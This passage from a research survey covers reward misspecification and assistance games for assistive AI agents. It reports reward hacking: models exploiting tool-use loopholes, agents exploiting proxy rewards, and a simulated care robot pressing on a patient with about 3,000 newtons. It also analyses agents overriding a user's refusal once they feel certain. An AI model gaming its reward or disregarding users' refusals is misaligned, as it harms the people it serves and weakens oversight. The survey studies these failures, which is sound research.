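One objection to realistic penalties is that they can stop an agent from learning. A car that crashes constantly early in training would learn to stay parked. Yao and colleagues found that a flat penalty similarly discouraged their small language models from submitting answers. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a lower one and raising it to the true value as the agent improves. Designers can then base the true penalty on what people want and adjust only the training penalty to help the agent learn.

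### How the same fault grows with capability

Pan and colleagues, whose simulated cars stopped on the ramp, sort misspecified rewards into three kinds.

- *Misweighting* means a wrong weight, such as too small a penalty for prompts.
- An *ontological* misspecification uses a poor proxy, such as a tap on "done" for a swallowed pill.
- A *scope* misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area or time. An assistant might count its own prompts but ignore reminders from the user's other devices.

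To see what happens as agents become more capable, the researchers trained models of very different sizes on the same faulty rewards. In four of the nine cases, true performance fell suddenly at a certain size because the larger models adopted a different strategy. One of these was a misweighted reward that took away too few points when cars at a bottleneck changed lanes. In another, the reward for an agent that set social-distancing rules during a simulated epidemic had no penalty for politically unpopular rules. Larger models imposed strict rules before many infections were visible, which kept both illness and average restrictions low but would probably have angered the public.

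In most of the cases, the faulty reward was still positively correlated with the true one, so a correlation check would have wrongly suggested that it was sound. Performance also declined too abruptly to give a warning. For example, if a tablet earned a point for every tap on "done", a simple agent might learn to send its reminders at breakfast. A more capable agent might learn that people tap fastest when the message covers the recipe they are reading, and tests of the simple agent would not reveal this.

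The experiment closest to assistance is a less clear case of misalignment. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, larger models lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because they judge it from the perspective of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who cared more about health than money would have preferred the larger models, so whether those models were misaligned depends on which patient's preferences are used.

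*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites more recent evidence from language models. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in tool use 0.6 percent of the time, while R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 percent of the time. The survey warns against generalising from one family of models and one set of tasks. Because the loopholes were all in tool use, the comparison can't show whether more training would also make an assistant better at exploiting a poor measure of burden.

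### What happens to an objective nobody wrote down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that leaving out an objective can do unlimited harm under certain conditions. They describe the world by several attributes, such as how much help a person gets and how much autonomy the person keeps. The person always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent's reward function includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps increasing its reward as far as it can.

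The main condition is that, for any level of satisfaction, the attainable states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The theorem then states that

for any level of satisfaction, however low, the agent will eventually push the person down to it or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough

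and this holds whichever attributes the designer includes, as long as at least one is missing. The proof rests on a simple observation. Among all the states the person would accept, take the one with the highest reward. The agent can still take a little more of the omitted attribute and use it to increase a listed one, so it moves on to a state the person would not accept.

Suppose an assistant can trade help, *h*, against autonomy, *a*, as long as h + a is at most 4, and the person's satisfaction is

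2 − 2^(−h) − 2^(−a)

Each extra unit of either attribute then matters half as much as the last. The assistant's reward function contains only *h*.

| Help *h* | Autonomy *a* | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

At first the assistant makes the person happier, so a short trial would look like a success. If autonomy cannot fall below 1, the person's satisfaction ends at 1.38, which is still better than with no help. If autonomy can fall to −4, the result is very bad. The theorem therefore applies better to agents with wide powers than to COACH, which could only talk, wait or call someone. A budget for interruptions helps by setting a minimum for the attribute it protects, even if the reward function ignores that attribute.

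If the designer includes autonomy but gives it an eighth of its proper weight, with the same curve as before, the assistant stops at h = 3.5 and a = 0.5. Satisfaction there is 1.20, which is below the best possible 1.50 but above the starting point. A plain weighted sum is more sensitive to wrong weights. With the reward h + 0.9a, moving a unit from autonomy to help always gains 0.1 points, so the assistant takes all the autonomy it can, as it would if the designer had left autonomy out.

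Most of the assistive reward functions above are sums of this kind, with the same penalty for the first prompt and the tenth. They usually don't lead to endless prompting because prompts become less useful. Once someone has finished washing their hands, for example, another prompt adds no reward. If interrupting always increased the total reward, the agent would keep doing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. First, the agent can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Second, the person can revise the reward function regularly, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current situation. The second remedy works only if the agent changes things slowly enough and doesn't waste what people value. Without these assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

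### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In a typical system, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent with each one, and the language model revises the best one after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on 21 tasks. Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and the language models mainly adjusted the coefficients. These systems seem to work in much the same way as Booth and colleagues' participants, but faster.

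Some of the tasks came from Assistax, a set of simulations in which a robot helps a patient. The benchmark scores the robot with a hand-written reward function that the language model cannot see. One agent earned at least 75 percent of the available score for scratching an itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. The agent did poorly on a second Assistax reward function, intended to represent what patients prefer. The benchmark's designers had therefore written down the relevant objective but left it out of the function that produced the score.

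Two of the researchers also watched recordings and rated whether each agent had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the official scores on a set of simpler robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 on Assistax. Contact force is hard to see on video, and a vision-language model that judges the same recordings will probably miss it too. The raters agreed less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether the robot had completed its task.

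There were only two raters, and the patients were simulated. But these tasks are closer to assistance than those in the other reward-design experiments here, and much of what matters to an assistant's user is as hard to see as pressure on an arm. For example, a transcript doesn't show that someone stopped cooking to answer a question. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes other ways rewards written by language models go wrong, and proposes a set of diagnostics to flag them during revision. These diagnostics can help only with faults that affect the data the program receives.

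### Are explicit weights easier to correct?

Defenders of explicit weights can reply that every reward function contains errors and that errors in a written one are easier to find. Knox and colleagues' results support this reply. Using only arithmetic, and without training any agents, they found that seven reward functions ranked crashing above staying parked. The detectors Pan and colleagues tested had to rely on behaviour instead, comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

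The driving papers had passed peer review despite these faults. Only one of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave the full reward function and the settings needed to interpret it, and they had to write to the researchers for the missing details. Others therefore need more than a few published weights to check a tradeoff.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an alignment score helps people as they choose reward weights. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights for a version of Lunar Lander. To learn what an expert wanted, they watched 15 pairs of recorded landings and saw which landing in each pair the expert preferred. They could all see the score that their current weights gave to each landing. Six of them also saw the alignment score, which is based on Kendall's tau and measures how well the ranking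 produced by their weights matched the expert's preferences. Weights that rank 12 of the 15 pairs correctly and 3 wrongly, with no ties, get an alignment score of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

| | Without alignment score | With alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lands on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Average number of changes to the weights | 50 | 44 |

The group with the alignment score also reported about 30 percent less mental workload. The other five practitioners could inspect explicit weights and had enough information to count the disagreements themselves, yet their agents usually missed the pad. The success rates are very uncertain with such small groups, although the difference between them was statistically significant.

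A similar check would suit assistive agents, since caregivers could compare pairs of recorded handwashes without stating any weights. But Muslimani and colleagues gave participants a complete list of objectives, so we can't tell from the study whether the alignment score would help someone notice a missing objective. The expert was also one of the researchers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, warns that the score can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

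The choice of test cases also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used a program to search for driving situations that would reveal faults in a proposed reward function. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. The situations the program chose led to better reward functions than difficult or random ones did, although the designer who corrected the rewards was simulated. For COACH, a similarly easy-looking case might be a capable person who washes slowly, whom few designers would think to include in a test of dementia care.

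Adding a term for every fault does not fully solve the problem either. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each component added to guide learning gives an agent one more thing to exploit. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for agents that treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a perfect statement of it.

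## Inverse reward design and assistance games: treating the weights as uncertain

If the kitchen tablet's designer writes a penalty of 2 points per prompt, the tablet treats that number as final. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an agent instead treat a written reward function as evidence about the designer's true objective, and interpret it in light of the situations where the designer tested it.

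In the tablet's original test kitchen, any penalty between 1.0 and about 2.3 makes the one-step rule prompt after one "no movement" reading. A designer whose true penalty is 1.2 therefore gets the same behavior by writing 2. If a new sensor later gives a 15 percent chance that the person needs help, the tablet would prompt with a penalty of 1.2 but stay silent with a penalty of 2. It has no good reason to rely on the 2 in this case, because the designer chose it for a kitchen where the difference didn't matter.

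### How likely a designer is to write a given reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment, meaning the one they had in mind. In their model,

probability of writing a reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well the resulting behaviour does in the training environment, scored by the true reward, and β is how good the designer is at this job. It works like the sharpness setting of a Boltzmann-rational policy. If two versions lead to the same behaviour in training, the designer is equally likely to write either one, whatever β is.

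The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one. Suppose the written reward has no penalty for announcing someone's medication in front of visitors, and nobody tested the tablet with visitors in the room. A designer who wanted that penalty was as likely to leave it out as to include it, because it made no difference in testing. The agent should therefore stay as uncertain about the penalty as it was before it saw the written reward.

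An exact calculation would compare the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. As a shortcut, the agent can work out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treat that behaviour as expert demonstrations. The number of demonstrations it assumes increases with β.

### Unfamiliar terrain

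Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in "Lavaland", a grid that a simulated robot crosses to reach a target. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the written reward balanced a short path against staying off the grass. The test maps also contained 5 percent lava, which the designer had forgotten. The researchers measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the easier versions, the robot had a separate variable for each type of terrain, or two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava. In the harder versions, it received only 50 raw measurements per square, with none for lava. Robots that treated the written reward as evidence drove into lava less often than those that followed it literally. This advantage was clearest when the reward depended directly on the raw measurements. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass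 or target, every method did worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

The researchers drew some of the written rewards for these tests at random and fixed the others themselves, rather than having people design them. They also modeled mistakes as random, so their model doesn't cover a systematic habit such as judging each situation by how good it is at that moment, which misled most of Booth and colleagues' participants.

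*Inverse Reward Design* uses a single training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them into one estimate of the true objective. For the tablet, the designer could write one reward for quiet mornings and another for mornings with visitors, without finding numbers that suit both. The method assumes that each reward depends only on the true objective and its own environment, so a misunderstanding that affects all the rewards would look like agreement among them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states other things such methods take as known, including the options the designer chose from and how the agent will plan.

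### Planning for the worst plausible reward

An agent that maximises the average of its possible rewards makes the same choices as one that uses the average weights, so the uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead samples possible weights and picks the route with the best worst-case score.

Suppose prompting someone in front of a visitor scores 8 points more than silence if they don't mind, and 2 points less if they do. If both cases are equally likely, prompting gains 3 points on average, so an agent that maximises average reward will prompt. A cautious agent that maximises the worst-case reward will stay silent, because prompting could score −2 relative to silence.

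That decision depends on which option counts as zero. If the designer measures everything relative to prompting, a prompt scores 0 and silence scores −8 or +2, so the cautious agent now prompts to avoid the −8, although nothing about the person has changed. Minimax regret avoids this because it compares each option with the best alternative under the same weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and found that the average features of the training environment worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A reminder agent that uses silence as the reference favours silence whenever it is unsure, even when the person needs the medicine badly.

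The robot can also compute the worst case over the whole route or separately for each step. Computing it for each step was much more reliable in preliminary tests, because no single sample had to capture every danger. But the cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing this.

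### The user's weights as a hidden state

Uncertainty about the weights affects even an agent that maximises average reward if the agent can still learn. In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, such as the weights. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and others (2016), who called it "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

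According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that once the designer fixes a model of how the person behaves, finding the agent's best policy in such a game is the same as solving a POMDP, so it doesn't require planning for two players at once. The unknown weights become part of the hidden state. The person's actions, answers and complaints are observations, and the agent's belief state includes a probability for each possible set of weights.

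COACH's POMDP had fixed weights. Boutilier's interview program treated the weights as hidden, but it could only ask another question or stop. In an assistance game, the agent chooses between asking a question, helping, waiting and watching.

The agent needs an initial belief about the weights, and its surroundings can help supply one. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah points out that people have usually already arranged the places where they live to suit themselves. A care robot that finds a walking frame beside the bed can infer that someone wants it there. Shah finds this evidence particularly useful for things that should stay as they are, which people often forget to specify. But used alone, it makes an agent favour the current state too strongly, so the agent has to combine it with other evidence.

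### Asking, waiting and acting on one scale

Suppose a user will lose 4 points without a prompt, and a prompt is certain to prevent this loss. The prompt itself subtracts either 1 or 5 points, with equal probability, depending on how much this user dislikes being interrupted. Prompting is therefore either 3 points better than silence or 1 point worse. On average it is 1 point better, so an agent that can't learn any more should prompt.

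If the agent could learn the cost of prompting first, it would prompt when the cost is 1 and stay silent when it is 5. That is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 on average, so the information is worth 0.5, and a question is worth asking if it costs less than 0.5. The table uses an assumed cost of 0.2 per question and includes the option of waiting ten minutes. Waiting loses 0.2 through delay and gives a 30 percent chance that the user's behaviour, such as silencing their phone, will reveal the cost of prompting.

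| First action | Value if a prompt costs 1 | Value if a prompt costs 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt now | 3 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Wait, then decide | 2.8 | −0.9 | 0.95 |
| Ask, then decide | 2.8 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

Asking is best here. If the penalty for asking were 0.6, prompting immediately would be better. If waiting had no penalty, waiting would beat prompting by 0.15. The designer doesn't need separate rules for when to ask and when to wait.

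The value of a question also depends on what else could reveal the answer. If the same user will need a prompt on ten mornings and never reacts to one, the question is worth 5 points in total. But if the user's reaction to the first prompt would show how much they mind, the agent could prompt once and adjust. The question would be worth only 0.5 again, because it would improve only the first morning.

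### If the model of the user is wrong

These calculations assume that the user's answer is accurate. If it is right 80 percent of the time, an answer of "1" makes a prompt worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, and an answer of "5" makes it worth −0.2, so the agent stays silent. The average reward after asking falls from 1.5 to 1.1, and the question is worth only 0.1. At 75 percent accuracy, the question is worth nothing, but an agent that wrongly assumes perfect answers would still value it at 0.5. At 70 percent, following the answers earns 0.9, which is less than the 1 the agent would earn by prompting without asking, even if asking carried no penalty.

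Users may also still be learning what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies simulated people who repeatedly choose among options while learning which they prefer. When the agent's model included this learning, its help improved results for all four types of learner that had room to improve. When the agent assumed that people already knew their preferences and made occasional mistakes, its help could be worse than none. For example, someone new to a reminder app might dismiss the first few prompts to see what happens, and an agent that assumed they already knew their preferences would conclude that they hate prompts. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the researchers later worried that the setting was too simplified to be interesting, but still counted the need to model learning among the paper's main contributions.

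*Learning known information* makes the more basic objection that people may not have a complete reward function for the agent to discover. They have partial preferences that make sense in familiar situations, and the "true" reward is whatever some procedure produces by combining them. If so, the agent's designer has to choose that procedure. *Reward functions and updating assumptions* argues that replies to such criticism leave the problem in the assumptions the agent uses to interpret behaviour.

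Defenders can improve the user model without claiming it is perfect. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* (2018) gives a much faster way to solve these games that doesn't assume people act rationally, so a designer can use a more realistic model. The designer can also estimate the model from recorded behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. By contrast, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids inferring the reward, partly because slight errors in an inferred reward can cause serious harm. Its empowerment objective has its own problem, as the example of the wheelchair stuck at the crossroads showed.

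### If the true objective is not on the list

Suppose the designer allows for only two possible penalties per prompt, 1 and 3. A prompt then has a net value of 3 or 1, so prompting looks right in either case and the agent has no reason to ask which one applies. If the true penalty for this user is 5, each complaint makes the agent more confident that the penalty is 3, and it keeps prompting.

One reply is to give unlikely values some probability. Suppose the designer gives a 5 percent probability to a penalty of 5 points per prompt and divides the rest equally between 1 and 3 points. Users for whom the right penalty is 1, 3 or 5 points complain after a given prompt with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. After two complaints in a row, the expected gain from another prompt is still about 0.2 points. After three, there is an expected loss of about 0.4 points, so the agent stops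 prompting.

This works for a number outside the expected range, but it can't add an objective that no variable represents. If the tablet can't tell whether visitors are present, no prior over its weights can represent a dislike of being reminded in company. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Their example is a robot that receives terrain as colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would express what the designer wants. Omitted attributes therefore remain a problem, although an agent that considers more possible objectives will omit fewer of them.

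### What the question costs

Like Boutilier's interview program, the agent needs a value for how much a question bothers the user, which is nearly the same quantity the question is meant to measure. If a question bothers each user in the worked example half as much as a prompt, the average penalty for asking is 1.5, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer is useful for more than three mornings.

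The agent could treat the penalty for asking a question as another unknown, but then it would need to ask about that too. However, it only needs to know the penalty precisely enough to compare it with the value of the answer. If the penalty for a short question is certainly less than 0.3 and the answer is worth 0.5, the agent can ask without knowing the exact penalty.

Another option is to let the user set the penalty for interruptions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants to maximise a reward that depends on numerical penalty coefficients, so that one assistant can adapt to different penalties. The designer then doesn't have to choose a single penalty for everybody, but the user still has to express their feelings about interruptions as a number.

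### Certainty ends deference

An agent that is unsure of a user's weights has a reason to ask and to take refusals seriously, but that reason weakens as the agent learns. Let *p* be the agent's probability that a prompt carries a penalty of 1 point. As long as *p* is at least 0.25, a perfect answer in the worked example is worth 1 − *p* points. At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.5, as before, but at *p* = 0.95 it is only 0.05, so the agent won't ask a question that carries a penalty of 0.2.

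The same thing happens to refusals. Suppose users for whom a prompt costs 5 say "no more reminders" 90 percent of the time, and those for whom it costs 1 say it 10 percent of the time, perhaps out of passing irritation. If *p* starts at 0.5, a refusal lowers it to 0.1 and the agent stops. If *p* starts at 0.95, a refusal lowers it only to 0.68. A prompt is still worth 4 × 0.68 − 1, or about 1.7 points, so the agent continues. The agent overrides a first refusal whenever *p* starts above 0.75. If *p* starts at 0.999, the user has to refuse four times before the agent stops.

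A defender of assistance games can reply that this is the right behaviour if the probabilities are accurate. In that case, about two-thirds of users who refuse in these circumstances would be better off with the prompt, and an agent that always obeyed would let them miss doses because of a moment's irritation.

But an agent can become certain for bad reasons, such as a narrow prior or a user model that mistakes every refusal for forgetfulness. It then disregards the user's objections just when they could correct it. The calculation also assigns no value to respecting a refusal for its own sake. A 2-point penalty for ignoring one would reverse the decision at *p* = 0.95, but the designer would then have to choose another weight. A hard rule that a refusal always stops the prompts, like the permission limits in Tang and colleagues' framework, works even if every probability is wrong. If the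 probabilities are right, the rule gives up an expected 1.7 points in this example, which seems acceptable in many settings but perhaps not for a medicine that someone can't safely miss.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years, researchers solved assistance games only with small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues set an assistance game in the building game Minecraft, in which a person sees the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. The grid has 1,100 positions and more than 10^400 possible plans. The pair gains 1 point when either player places or removes a block correctly, and loses 1 point when either does so incorrectly.

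PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Yao and colleagues' small models similarly stopped submitting answers. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

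AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. With a simulated builder, the assistant completed 27 percent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward finished about 96 percent of the house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. Those trained only to imitate recordings of people were too slow because small errors accumulated. Builders that combined imitation with planning matched people's pace and seemed to produce the best assistants, although the recordings came from just five people.

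Real participants then built the same house with different assistants.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that the assistant removed similar blocks after they removed one or two wrong ones. This is good evidence that an agent can work usefully with a hidden goal and learn from corrections. It is much weaker evidence about tradeoffs, because the hidden goal was the house plan, not how the person weighs help against interruption. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, and the reward had no term for burden or autonomy.

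In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for assistance games that repeat many times. They measure how far the human and the AI fall short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

### Questions, drafts and corrections

Language-model assistants can ask questions, but their users' possible intentions are too varied to list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) approximates the calculation with a method called REVOIR. In its question-answering tests, a language model proposes up to five interpretations of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then decides whether to ask by much the same rule as Dong and colleagues' method, using simulated answers to estimate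 the gain from a question.

Unlike that method, REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a response. Suppose the assistant's best guess is right 60 percent of the time, and the penalty is 0.2 for asking a question and 0.3 for needing a correction. Responding immediately loses 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on average, which is better than losing 0.2 by asking. If a wrong guess would instead delete a file worth 5 points, the expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the assistant should ask.

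Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. With GPT-5.4-mini, two rival methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers of nearly the same quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In tests with a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason, apparently because they spent the extra time improving their answers.

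The second test used ADAPT, a household cooking simulation unrelated to the physical-activity trial of the same name. The assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
| REVOIR, users unlike those in its examples | 56% |
| REVOIR, users like those in its examples | 59% |

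REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. The share of preferences it satisfied was about 6 percentage points higher than for an assistant that always asked.

These results provide little evidence about whether REVOIR's penalty for asking a question was the right size. In the cooking test, the penalty was 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1, so a question was worth asking if it raised satisfaction by just 0.05 percentage points. In the factual test, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rose with length. REVOIR must therefore have limited its questions mainly because of its estimates of what the answers would add. Those estimates depend on the five interpretations, and if the user meant something else, even a well-chosen question may only help the assistant choose among wrong interpretations.

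People who checked parts of the factual test agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic judgement of answer quality in 41 of 57. REVOIR also still performed fairly well when its model of the user was inaccurate. But nobody has yet tested it with real users, who might find a question more or less annoying than its assigned penalty implies.
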